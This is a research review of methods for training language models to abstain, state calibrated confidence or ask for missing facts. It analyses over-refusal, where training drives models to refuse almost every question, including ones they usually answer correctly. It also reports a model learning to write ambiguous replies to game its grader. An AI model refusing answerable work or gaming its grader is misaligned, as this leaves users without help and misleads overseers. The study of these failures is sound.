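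The reward also teaches something different from TruthRL's. Refusing a sound problem earns nothing, so even a guess that is very unlikely to be right has a higher expected reward. Refusing helps only if the problem might be defective. If a model would solve a problem 20% of the time when it is sound, refusing has the higher expected reward once the chance of a defect exceeds about 17%. If it would solve the problem 90% of the time, the chance of a defect has to exceed 47%. The reward therefore encourages the model to refuse hard problems that are probably sound.

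The training data may add to the problem. When Shi and colleagues checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had altered, about 13% did not meet their standard for unanswerable problems. If many of those still had answers, the reward encouraged the model to refuse questions it could have solved. A refusal also doesn't tell the user which fact is missing, so a developer might want to reward the model more for asking for that fact than for abstaining.

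### Giving up partway through a solution

A reasoning model can generate thousands of tokens before giving a wrong answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) developed a way to stop the model earlier. They leave the language model unchanged and add a small network that reads its internal activity after every token. They train this network on finished solutions, labelling every partial solution by whether the final answer was right. The network can then estimate the chance that an unfinished solution will reach the right answer.

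A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns the value of the fallback, such as asking an expert or a stronger model. The system stops when its estimated chance of success falls below the reward for abstaining. If the fallback is worth 0.75, the system should stop whenever that chance is below 75%, which is the same threshold as in a three-way reward with a penalty of 3 for wrong answers.

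Davidov and colleagues prove that, with perfect estimates, this rule never lowers the expected reward compared with finishing every solution, but it can stop too soon. Suppose the fallback is worth 0.5 and a half-finished solution has a 45% chance of success, so the system stops. The next few lines might have had an even chance of raising that estimate to 90% or dropping it to zero. Writing those lines, and stopping only if the estimate drops to zero, would earn 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 on average.

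The table covers two open models tested on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. It shows the share of completed answers that were right when each system stopped on 90% of the problems.

| Model | Accuracy with no abstention | Stopping at any token | Best method that decides at a fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini-4k-Instruct | 16% | 64% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 43% | 91% | 75% |

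Phi-3 would answer only ten of every 100 problems and get about six right, but it would get 16 right if it answered them all. Stopping less often gave smaller gains. On GSM8K, stopping 10% of solutions raised selective accuracy from about 88% to 92%, and removed about five right answers and five wrong ones per hundred problems. The network worked almost as well on OlympiadBench when Davidov and colleagues trained it only on GSM8K, so it had learned more than the features of one set of problems.

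### Who should set the threshold

The right threshold depends on the harm from a wrong answer and on what happens if the model doesn't answer. Suppose a right answer has a value of 1, a wrong answer has a value of −H, and not answering has a value of F. Answering is better when q, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than (F + H)/(1 + H). A trivia game might deduct 1 point for a wrong answer and give 0 for not answering, so the threshold would be 50%.

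Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, and a wrong answer scores −9. If a pharmacist is available and that help makes F 0.5, the threshold is 95%. If nobody is available until morning and the delay makes F −1, the threshold is 80%. An answer with an 85% chance of being right is therefore worth giving in the second case but not in the first, even though the question is the same. These values are invented, but they show why one threshold can't serve both trivia and medicine, or even all medical questions.

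A model's developer doesn't usually know whether a pharmacist is available. The hospital or company that offers the service is better placed to set F and estimate the harm from mistakes. But it also wants to keep staff costs down, so in medicine a regulator or professional body may need to set a minimum threshold. Users know their own circumstances best, but few will be able to quantify them.

A fixed penalty trains a model for only one threshold, but whoever chooses the threshold needs a model that can follow it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier method, *Reinforced Hesitation*, which trains a separate model for each penalty. Pan and colleagues adjust the signal for abstaining to the model's success rate on each question, which accounts for the question's difficulty but not for the harm an error would do.

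Stating the threshold in the prompt would be more convenient. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model this way, choosing a random threshold for each example and setting the penalty to match. The model made fewer errors as training progressed, but it did not adapt properly to the stated threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* reports better control with its own training method, so the failure may not apply to every method.

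Another approach is to have the model state its confidence and let each operator choose a cut-off. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) derives rewards for this by adding up the three-way reward over all the thresholds that a stated confidence would pass. The simplest version weights every threshold equally, and a model that states confidence c earns c if it is right and c + ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. Stating 80% therefore earns 0.8 for a right answer and about −0.81 for a wrong one. The average reward is highest when c equals the true chance of being right, so overstating or understating confidence lowers it. A trivia service could then show answers with a stated confidence above 50%, while a medical service using the same model could require 95%, provided that each had checked the stated confidence against the model's accuracy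 on its own questions.

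## Why can such a reward end in refusing almost everything, and what prevents it?

Under a three-way reward, a model would earn the most by answering whenever its chance of being right is above the abstention threshold and declining otherwise. But training changes the model in small steps, and those steps can lead it to refuse almost everything instead. In experiments by Jha and colleagues, Granite abstained on every question when the reward for abstaining was +0.3. Later work found that the standard reward of 0 can have the same result, and that the average reward can keep rising while the model shifts toward abstaining.

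### The abstention trap

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. They compared a two-way reward, which gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, with TruthRL's three-way reward, which gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They plotted the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions during early training.

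With the two-way reward, abstentions soon disappeared and the share of right answers rose steadily. With the three-way reward, abstentions rose quickly and the share of right answers fell. This early drop occurred at all three batch sizes Gao and colleagues tried (the batch size is the amount of data used in each training step). At the smallest, 64, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning, which they call the abstention trap.

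They trace it to GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the training method that TruthRL also uses. GRPO takes a group of replies, here eight, and subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward. It then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training favours or discourages the reply.

Suppose a group contains six wrong answers, each with a reward of −1, and two abstentions, each with a reward of 0. The average reward is −0.75, and each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73. If the developer lowers the reward for abstaining to −0.9, the rewards move closer together, but the standard deviation that GRPO divides by shrinks in proportion, so the advantage is still +1.73. In this group, any reward for abstaining that is higher than the reward for an error gives abstentions the same advantage.

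Gao and colleagues sampled groups of replies from Llama and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training. Among the groups that affect how often a model abstains, the most common contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Training on these groups teaches the model to abstain before training has shown which questions it could learn to answer. Llama could learn to answer many more questions, since the two-way reward raised its share of right answers on test questions from 39% to 56%. But once all eight replies to a question are abstentions, they get the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing more from that question.

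### Why so little pulls the model back

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, offer a more general explanation. They treat the decision to answer as a gate. The model computes a score v for each question and answers with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−v))

A score of 0 gives a 50% chance of answering, and a score of −4.6 gives a 1% chance.

Two forces change this score during training. One comes from the average reward for answering, q(1 + L) − L, where q is the chance of being right and L is the penalty for an error. The other comes from the KL penalty, which most developers include in this kind of training. It grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model, and its purpose is to prevent large unwanted changes. Che and colleagues show that the two forces on v are

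reward: p(1 − p) × [q(1 + L) − L]

KL penalty: p(1 − p) × β(v₀ − v)

where v₀ is the original model's score and β is the weight of the penalty.

The gradients of the reward and the penalty both contain the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model answers. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. So as the model gets closer to refusing everything, the reward that could teach it to answer again and the penalty that should pull it back both have less effect.

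The reward signal fades because a model that rarely answers is rarely rewarded for being right. The KL penalty's effect fades because the penalty has an upper limit. For a model that originally answered 88% of questions, the penalty before multiplying by β is 2.04 if it now answers 1%, and 2.12 if it answers 0.01%. With β = 0.001, a common size, even total abstention lowers the reward by only about 0.002 points per question, while a single wrong answer can lower it by several points.

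The usual KL penalty averages the change from the original model over the new model's outputs. A penalty that averaged over the original model's outputs instead would grow without limit as the new model's chance of answering fell toward zero, and according to the theory, it would keep the model answering at least some of the time.

### Three conditions for a collapse

The developer wants the model to abstain sometimes, but the model also stops answering questions it can answer. The theory predicts this only under three conditions.

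First, answering every question must lose points on average, which happens when the average chance of being right is below the abstention threshold.

Second, the questions must share a bounded readout of confidence. In the theory, the score v is a common baseline plus a weight times a confidence signal between 0 and 1. Errors on hard questions lower the baseline, which makes the model less likely to answer easy ones too. A much larger weight on the confidence signal could offset this, but the weight grows very slowly once answers are rare. If each question had its own gate, the model would learn to answer the ones it knows and abstain on the others.

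Third, abstention must be an action, meaning a reply that the model can choose during training in place of an answer.

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on 30 of every 100 questions and a 10% chance on the other 70. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 4.5, answering a question from the first group earns 0.725 points on average, and answering one from the second loses 3.95.

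| What the model does | Share of questions answered | Average reward per question |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100% | −2.55 |
| Answers 10% of each group | 10% | −0.25 |
| Answers 1% of each group | 1% | −0.03 |
| Answers nothing | 0% | 0 |
| Answers only what it knows | 30% | +0.22 |

The average reward rises at every step as the model goes from answering everything to answering nothing. A developer who watches only that curve sees steady improvement, even though the model has stopped answering questions it gets right 95% of the time. Under the theory's assumptions, the remaining loss shrinks roughly as 1/t with training time t, so the curve rises quickly and then flattens just below zero, which a developer could easily take for a finished training run. Plotting coverage separately for questions the original model could answer would reveal the problem.

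In theory, the model can eventually recover from refusing almost everything, because the known questions still offer a small net reward. But the recovery time grows exponentially with the amount of weight the model has to put back on the confidence signal.

The results of Jha and colleagues fit the first condition well. Before training, Granite was right on about 48% of the questions it attempted, and it began to abstain heavily only when the threshold reached 50%. Qwen was right on about 70% of its attempts, above every threshold they tried, and it never came to refuse almost everything. However, two small models are not much evidence, and Jha and colleagues did not design the experiment to test this idea.

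### How group scores can erase the penalty

GRPO adds another problem when answers are rare. Suppose seven of eight replies are abstentions and one is an answer. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. For a single answer in a group of G replies, the size of the advantage is √(G − 1), whether the penalty for an error is 1, 4.5 or 9.

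So the model learns as if right and wrong answers counted equally. With a probability q of being right, the average push is proportional to

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

which is positive whenever q is above 50%. A developer who sets L = 4.5 intends a threshold of 4.5/5.5, or 82%. When answers are rare, the threshold that training applies is 50%.

A question that the model would get right 70% of the time falls between the two. Under the developer's rule, answering it loses 0.65 points on average, but GRPO pushes the model towards answering. Once answers become common again, the full penalty takes effect and pushes the model back towards abstaining. Che and colleagues calculate that the model settles at answering such questions roughly once per group, or about one reply in eight with groups of eight. The group size, rather than the penalty, then determines how often the model abstains on these questions.

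The same arithmetic may help explain why TruthRL's coverage barely changed when Zhang and colleagues varied its reward for abstaining. If all but one of the responses to a question are abstentions, the one answer has the same advantage whether abstaining earns −0.5, 0 or +0.5, so varying that reward makes no difference on questions where the model nearly always abstains.

One common addition to GRPO discards groups whose replies all have the same reward and samples new ones. This avoids wasted training steps, but each step needs more samples. Che and colleagues prove that it leaves the expected push from the reward per sample unchanged, so it cannot repair the collapse.

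### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues tested their predictions about GRPO by training a small gate on top of a frozen language model. As predicted, the size of the penalty did not affect the direction or strength of training when answers were rare. To test the collapse itself, they trained all of Qwen2.5-1.5B on factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They used a method that does not divide by the standard deviation, so that division could not cause the collapse.

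The model chose between answering and refusing with the first token of its reply, so the researchers could read the exact probability of each. They mixed questions the model usually answered correctly with ones it usually got wrong, in proportions that made answering everything lose points. They then tracked 500 other questions of the kind the model usually answered correctly.

In all three runs, the model's median probability of answering those questions fell from almost 100% to 0.8% or less within ten training steps, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.002%. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

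In a control experiment, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept everything else the same, including the KL penalty. The median probability of answering stayed at almost 100% in all three runs. So in the collapsed runs, the model had stopped answering easy questions because of its errors on hard ones. At the end of those runs, the push from the reward and the pull from the KL penalty were both practically zero, as the theory predicts.

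They ran the larger Qwen2.5-7B only once. When it had the option to abstain, it answered just 51% of the questions it could answer, so it was already cautious before training. By the tenth step, its median probability of answering had collapsed, and it stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps. The median recovered to almost 100% by the end, but the average was 65%, so the probability was still low for many questions. In the control run, the model learned to answer nearly everything.

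A developer would probably stop long before step 6,000, especially if the reward curve had flattened. But one run isn't enough to tell how often larger models recover or how long they take.

Che and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Both models belong to the same family, the questions have short answers, and the researchers chose the training mixture to meet the first condition. The models refused with a single designated token, so the experiments don't cover refusals in ordinary sentences. The proofs assume that answers and refusals depend on separate parameters, but a real language model uses the same parameters for both. The experiments suggest that the collapse can happen even with shared parameters, at least with this kind of gate.

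### Why TruthRL did not collapse

TruthRL reduced errors without refusing almost everything, and Che and colleagues suggest two explanations consistent with their theory. TruthRL sets the penalty to 1, so the intended threshold is already 50%, where GRPO can't shift it. Its training questions may also be easy enough, particularly with retrieved documents, that answering all of them doesn't lose points. Che and colleagues add that a rising reward is not evidence against a collapse, because the reward also rises during a collapse.

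The point about easy questions is only partly convincing. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave more wrong answers than right ones on TruthRL's four test sets, even with documents, so answering everything would have lost points. But training on right answers alone raised its accuracy to 52%, so the condition for a collapse may have held at first but not after the model improved. The outcome would then depend on whether the model learned to answer more questions correctly before it learned to abstain on them.

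*KARL* also fits this account. Llama started at 39% on Natural Questions and could reach 56%, and how severely it collapsed into refusing depended on the batch size. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained with the standard TruthRL reward still answered between 20% and 90% of questions. So with a penalty of 1, total collapse is possible but far from inevitable. Developers who set a higher penalty for medical or legal questions have more reason to worry, because a model that answers everything is then more likely to have a negative average reward.

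### Changing the reward for abstaining

Several methods keep abstention in training but adjust its reward to the difficulty of the question. TIAR, by Pan and colleagues, starts with the ordinary three-way reward and GRPO advantages. It then adds 1 − 2s to the advantage of each abstention, where s is the share of the group's attempted answers that were right.

If five of six attempts are right, s is 0.83 and each abstention loses 0.67, whereas if only one is right, each abstention gains 0.67. Pan and colleagues make this adjustment after GRPO has normalised the rewards. When they changed the reward itself instead, the group's average and spread also changed, which weakened the signal for rare right answers. Accuracy was 0.76 percentage points lower than with TruthRL.

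The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 656 questions and tested them on AbstentionBench. Their main measure was F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained with the share of its abstentions that were warranted. With Llama, TIAR beat TruthRL on 17 of the benchmark's 31 subsets. If the two methods were equally good, TIAR would win on at least 17 subsets by chance about 36% of the time.

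The paper also claims the best F1 in five of six categories, but only by counting a win or a tie with either model. Each result comes from a single training run, and the differences from TruthRL were usually small.

TIAR also does little to prevent the abstention trap. In a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, s is 0, so TIAR raises the advantage of each abstention from 1.73 to 2.73. This pushes the model harder to abstain in the groups that Gao and colleagues blame for the trap. If all eight replies abstain, there are no attempts to measure and TIAR adds nothing. Pan and colleagues did not report a collapse, but their training lasted only 20 steps.

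Gao and colleagues changed both the reward and the order of training. Their method, KARL, gives a right answer +1 and a wrong answer −1. Abstaining gets −1 if at least one of the model's eight replies to the question is right, because KARL then treats the question as one the model can answer. Otherwise, abstaining gets +1.

In the first stage, half the questions use the new reward and half use the two-way reward, under which a group containing only wrong answers and abstentions has no effect on training. The model can therefore improve its answers without losing the ability to abstain. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions. The table shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on Natural Questions.

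| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Two-way reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0 |
| Three-way reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

KARL removed many errors in both models without losing right answers. It also worked on other subjects, such as biomedicine, where Llama's right answers rose from 55.8% to 57.7% and its errors fell from 43.9% to 9.5%. The three-way reward cut biomedical errors further, to 4.0%, but right answers fell to 39.0%.

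On Natural Questions, Llama answered 13 more questions per hundred with KARL than with the three-way reward. It gave about 8 more right answers and 5 more wrong ones. By this result, KARL is better if an error does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

Qwen answered about 33 more, with a net increase of 14 right answers and 19 wrong ones. If each right answer adds a point and each wrong one subtracts a point, the three-way reward did better for Qwen, with 6.8 points per hundred questions against 2.1 for KARL. Gao and colleagues prefer a reliability score that penalises heavy abstention more. They say KARL has the highest score on every dataset with both models, but their table shows the three-way reward ahead for Qwen on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, by 91.1 to 89.4.

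The extra errors follow from KARL's reward, which penalises abstaining if even one reply in eight is right. If the other seven replies all attempt an answer, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the answer has more than about a 20% chance of being right. If the other replies abstain half the time, the threshold is about 31%. Both thresholds are well below the 50% that the three-way reward implies, so KARL suits uses where errors do little harm.

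The mixture in the first stage also matters. When Gao and colleagues used only the new reward from the start, Llama's right answers fell to 36.0%. When they used only the two-way reward in the first stage, Llama stopped abstaining altogether. As with Granite on the MATH problems, the second stage then had no abstentions to reward, and the model finished with 44.5% wrong answers. Training on very easy questions had almost the same result.

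Gao and colleagues also found that models could exploit the grader. When another language model classified each reply as right, wrong or an abstention, the model in training learned to write ambiguous replies. The grader could accept such a reply if it contained the right answer and count it as an abstention if it didn't. The researchers therefore had a program first search for phrases such as "I don't know", and sent only replies without them to the grader.

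UCPO, another method with changing rewards, did worse in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, an average of 32% of its answers were wrong. The average was 25% for the same models without UCPO training when Zhang and colleagues withheld answers on which repeated samples disagreed and kept the share of questions answered the same. A reward intended to prevent collapse can therefore work less well than applying a simple rule to the original model's output.

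### Scoring a confidence report

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention as an option during training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. The developer decides only after training how high c must be for the system to show the answer.

They score the report with the Brier rule, which deducts (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the average deduction is

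q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c²

= (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term of the second line depends on the report, and it is smallest when c = q, so reporting the actual chance of being right gets the best average score. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules.

The Brier score pushes the model's reported confidence, c, towards the true probability, q, with a gradient of 2(q − c). If a model reports 0 for an answer that is right 70% of the time, the gradient is 1.4. Unlike the gate's gradient, it disappears only when the report is correct. The model also still answers every question, so the developer can score every answer.

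Used alone, however, the Brier score rewards a model for making an answer worse, and saying so, whenever the answer's chance of being right is below 50%. For example, an answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.21 even if the model reports 30%. The model could avoid that penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward for being right. They prove that a more accurate answer always gets a higher expected reward if this added reward has more weight than the Brier score, and they give it twice the weight in their experiments.

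Damani and colleagues had already combined a reward for correctness with a Brier score in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). According to Che and colleagues, they proved that the best policy under the combined score is both accurate and calibrated. The later theory also explains why the confidence report should remain separate from the decision to abstain.

In simulations with L = 4.5 and a strong confidence signal, the best possible policy answered 47% of questions. The model with an abstain action answered none, and the one with a confidence report answered 44%. With a medium signal, the best policy answered 26%, the model with an abstain action again answered none, and the one with a confidence report answered 25%. Replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on changes to the model's parameters also kept the model with an abstain action from refusing everything when the signal was strong or medium,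 but not when it was weak.

The language models improved too. Qwen2.5-1.5B's coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and its Brier loss fell from 0.27 to 0.22. Coverage started low because the model's confidence readings were poor even for questions it usually got right. Qwen2.5-7B finished its single run with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier loss of 0.05.

The researchers used a simple trained classifier to read each model's confidence from its internal activity, so neither model had to write it in words or numbers. When a model does write a percentage, it chooses the tokens with some probability, so their training signal could fade in the same way as the gate's. Che and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to cause trouble because language models usually start out overconfident, but they did not test this.

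How the developer applies the threshold also matters. In one simulation, the model got no training signal for confidence reports below the threshold, where the system would withhold the answer anyway. The reports then gathered at the threshold, with learned confidence ending at 0.7499 for a threshold of 0.750. The model needs to learn accurate confidence over the whole range, including levels at which the system won't show an answer.

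### Training for accuracy and abstaining afterwards

The method that Zhang and colleagues compared with TruthRL also leaves abstention out of training, but a separate estimator judges the answers afterwards, so the model doesn't have to report its confidence. During training, an abstention earns −1, the same as a wrong answer, so the model can't learn to earn points by abstaining. This prevents the collapse that Che and colleagues describe.

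Training for accuracy raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points on the three sets of factual questions. Among the answers that remained after abstention, the error rate at the same coverage was lower than without this training in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.6 points on average.

But the training often made the model's own signs of doubt worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These signs included the model's word probabilities, its judgement of its own answer and the agreement between repeated samples. A probe of the model's internal activity remained more reliable because the researchers trained a new one after the model changed. A developer who retrains a model should therefore refit the estimator, and an old cut-off may no longer give the expected error rate.

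The probe needs answers that someone has already marked right or wrong, but it adds little computation to each new question. Comparing repeated samples avoids the marking, but the model has to answer each question several times.

With the probe, the method's error rate was on average 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's and 9.4 points lower than UCPO's when they answered the same share of questions. Its advantage over TruthRL was much smaller. A cut-off gives the operator less control over a model that has already learned to abstain, because it can withhold more answers but can't recover those the model never gave.

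The operator still has to choose the cut-off. *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Oehri, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes UniCR, a system that sets it from an error budget. UniCR estimates the probability that an answer is right from several clues, such as word probabilities, agreement between samples, support from retrieved documents and the results of running any code. It then uses a calibration set, a collection of questions with known answers, to find a cut-off that keeps errors within the budget. The paper's provenance is doubtful, since most of the authors' e-mail addresses are placeholders, so its reported gains need independent confirmation. Its method belongs to an established family called conformal risk control.

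This kind of guarantee limits errors but does not ensure that the system answers any particular share of questions, so a system that refused everything would meet it. Suppose a hospital sets an error limit of 5%, and the system answers 70% of questions like those in the calibration set. If the hospital then uses it for rare diseases and the estimated probabilities fall, perhaps only 15% of answers will pass the cut-off. The errors may stay within the limit, but most of the staff's questions will go unanswered.

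If the system remains confident about the unfamiliar diseases, it may exceed the budget instead. Conformal guarantees normally assume that new questions come from the same source as the calibration set. According to its abstract, UniCR "remains valid under distribution shift", meaning when the questions change, but the standard guarantee doesn't cover that case.

The budget must also be defined as a share of either all questions asked or only those answered. In UniCR's conformal version, the loss is 1 when the system gives a wrong answer and 0 when it gives a right one or abstains. A 5% limit on the average loss allows an average of 5 wrong answers per 100 questions asked. If the system answers only 15 of those questions, a third of its answers could be wrong without breaking the limit. A hospital that wants at most 5% of the answers it reads to be wrong has to set the limit on answered questions.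 It also has to recheck both the error rate and the coverage when the questions change.

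## Can a model be trained to say what its answer depends on?

An error limit can stop a hospital's system from showing unreliable answers, but it doesn't tell staff why an answer is missing. Sometimes the question lacks necessary information. If a nurse asks for a dose without giving the patient's weight, no single number is right, however much the model knows about the drug. The model could ask for the weight or give the dose per kilogram, and either would help more than "I don't know". Models rarely address missing information unprompted. When Sadi and colleagues removed the subject from factual questions, only 5.7% of the attempted answers mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption.

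### Five responses to a missing fact

Suppose a tank holds 600 litres and already contains 120, and a pump fills it at a steady rate. How long will it take to fill the tank? The answer depends on the pump's rate, which the question doesn't give. At 40 litres a minute, it would take 12 minutes.

In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort possible replies into five kinds. Their training method, Ask-Condition-Abstain RL, gives each kind its own reward, and their test gives each kind a score from 0 to 100.

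| Response | Example | Training reward | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent invention | "12 minutes." | −1.0 | 0 |
| Stated assumption | "Assuming 40 litres a minute, 12 minutes." | −0.3 | 25 |
| Abstention | "The question doesn't give enough information." | 0.3 | 50 |
| Conditional answer | "480 ÷ r minutes, where r is the pump's rate in litres per minute." | 0.6 | 75 |
| Question | "How many litres does the pump deliver per minute?" | 1.0 | 100 |

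### Making problems with a known gap

Training a model this way requires many problems that each lack exactly one necessary fact. Tong and colleagues make them from ordinary mathematics problems. A language model first splits each problem into background, conditions and question. It then writes the solution as a graph, with arrows from each fact to the results that depend on it. In the tank problem, arrows lead from the capacity and the current contents to the 480 litres still needed, and from that figure and the pump's rate to the time. If the problem also gave the tank's colour, no arrow would lead from the colour to the answer.

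The system picks a condition that the answer depends on and damages it, for example by deleting a number, making an exact relation vague, or narrowing a rule so that it no longer covers the case. In one original problem, a ten-question contest gives 5 points for each right answer and takes away 2 for each wrong one. A contestant who answered every question and scored 29 must have got seven right. In the damaged version, right answers still add points and wrong ones subtract them, but the amounts are missing, so the number of right answers depends on what those amounts are.

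A language model then rewrites the damaged problem to read naturally, and another check discards it if the original solution was faulty or the new version still has an answer. Human experts labelled 556 problems to test how well the check detects remaining answers. Its results matched their labels 93% of the time, but about 6% of the problems it accepted did not meet the experts' standard. If some of those could still be solved, training may have penalised correct solutions as if they were made up.

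This process produced 120,000 training problems. During reinforcement learning, about 30% of the problems were damaged, and a language model classified each reply as one of the five kinds. On the undamaged problems, the model being trained was rewarded for correct answers.

The model can't always tell which problems are damaged, so the rewards may also affect its replies to sound ones. Suppose a right answer to a sound problem earns 1 and any other reply to it earns 0. If the model would solve a sound version of the problem 20% of the time, asking a question has a higher expected reward than answering once the chance of a missing fact exceeds about 9%. With the "I don't know" reward in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, the cut-off was about 17%. It is lower here because of the heavy penalty for inventing a missing fact without saying so, and that penalty could teach a model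 to question hard problems that are sound.

### What the training changed

Tong and colleagues tested the method on their Missing-Premise Benchmark, a set of 274 damaged problems that three human experts had checked. GPT-5 classified the replies. The table gives the average score on this benchmark and the accuracy on GSM8K, where every question has an answer.

| Training | Qwen3-8B: behaviour score | Qwen3-8B: GSM8K | Qwen3-14B: behaviour score | Qwen3-14B: GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: behaviour score | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: GSM8K |
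|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 8.66 | 93.85% | 5.29 | 94.84% | 6.18 | 84.15% |
| "I don't know" | 48.72 | 88.02% | 49.43 | 89.72% | 51.29 | 83.28% |
| Ask-Condition-Abstain RL | 51.73 | 91.50% | 57.20 | 90.60% | 53.56 | 81.43% |

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B scored 22.81, so training on correct answers alone made it more likely to invent missing facts. Both of the other methods reversed this. For the Qwen models, Ask-Condition-Abstain RL lowered GSM8K accuracy less than "I don't know" training did, which suggests that needless questions were not a large problem there. For Llama, it lowered accuracy more. On LiveBench, a broader test of answerable questions, Qwen3-8B scored 59.0 with either Ask-Condition-Abstain RL or answer-only training. On the science problems of SciBench, it scored 53.7 with Ask-Condition-Abstain RL and 56.0 with answer-only training.

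The scores for missing facts are less impressive given that a program that abstained on every damaged problem would score 50. Qwen3-8B's 3-point lead over "I don't know" training is equivalent to about 33 of the 274 replies moving up one step, for example from an abstention to a formula. Qwen3-14B's lead is equivalent to about 85 replies moving up one step, which is better evidence that the model learned to do more than decline. Abstentions became common early in training, and formulas and questions then gradually replaced some of them.

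The test also uses the same ranking of replies as the training reward. Training a model only to abstain gives it no incentive to score above 50, so the comparison favours the new method from the start. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this and call for independent scoring. It is unclear how many points each label should earn, but the judge's labels seem reliable, since human experts agreed with them on 98% of the sampled replies from GPT-5 and 95% of those from a large Qwen3 model.

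Unanswerable problems from other researchers provide a check, though only a partial one because the scoring isn't independent. On UMWP, a set of mathematical word problems, Qwen3-8B scored 51.50 with the new method and 45.74 with "I don't know" training.

The UMWP results also suggest that a prompt can produce much of the gain in abstention. After answer-only training, Qwen3-8B scored 8.84, so it abstained on at most 18% of the problems. When Tong and colleagues added a sentence inviting it to reply "I don't know", it earned credit for declining on 74%. The new method reached 91% with the same sentence. They conclude that prompting is not enough, but they base this on a different prompt, which asked the model to express uncertainty and scored 32.01. Their conclusion is too strong for plain abstention, though training may still be necessary to get formulas and questions.

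In a shorter series of runs, raising the share of damaged problems in the training mixture from 10% to 30% and then 50% increased Qwen3-8B's score on the Missing-Premise Benchmark from 28 to 44 and then 53. Over the same increases, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 92% to 90% and then 82%.

### Does a stated assumption deserve a penalty?

Under these rewards, "Assuming 40 litres a minute, 12 minutes" scores lower than "The question doesn't give enough information". Many users would prefer the first answer because it includes the missing fact as an assumption and gives a result that is right if the assumption holds. Someone whose pump delivers 20 litres a minute can see that the time will double.

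A penalty may still be justified, because a reader in a hurry may remember "12 minutes" and skip the assumption, or may not know whether the assumption holds. In a randomised study by Anthropic, which Zhang and Coston describe in the work on risk prediction below, 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been instructed to favour. Experts who can overrule a model's choice may therefore not do so.

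The harm an assumption does depends on how likely it is to be wrong and what happens if it is. It is fine for a recipe to assume medium eggs, but a drug dose that assumes a 70-kilogram adult could kill a child. Ask-Condition-Abstain RL nevertheless gives both replies the same reward, −0.3.

The fixed values also reward the model most for asking about every missing fact, because a question always earns more than a formula, and a formula always earns more than an abstention. The formula earns less than the question even when the user is unlikely to know the rate. A good reply might combine several kinds: "480 litres divided by the pump's rate, so 12 minutes at 40 litres a minute. Do you know the rate?" A system that assigns one label to each reply gives no extra credit for the combination.

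### Naming the problem without fixing it

In practical work, the missing premise is often which question the user wants answered. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models to write programs that predict risk from past records. In each case, earlier decisions had changed the outcomes in those records.

A child-welfare hotline must decide which reports to investigate. Suppose 100 families have identical records, and 40% would be reported again within six months if nobody stepped in, compared with 10% if they received an investigation and services. If the hotline investigated 80 of the families, 8 of those and 8 of the other 20 would be reported again. A program trained on all 100 records would predict a risk of 16%, but the hotline needs to know the 40% risk without intervention. If it relied on the 16% figure, it might leave such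 families without help.

The usual remedy is to train only on the families that the hotline did not investigate. That works if those families were otherwise similar to the rest. If staff chose not to investigate when callers sounded less worried, and the records don't show this, the prediction will still be too low.

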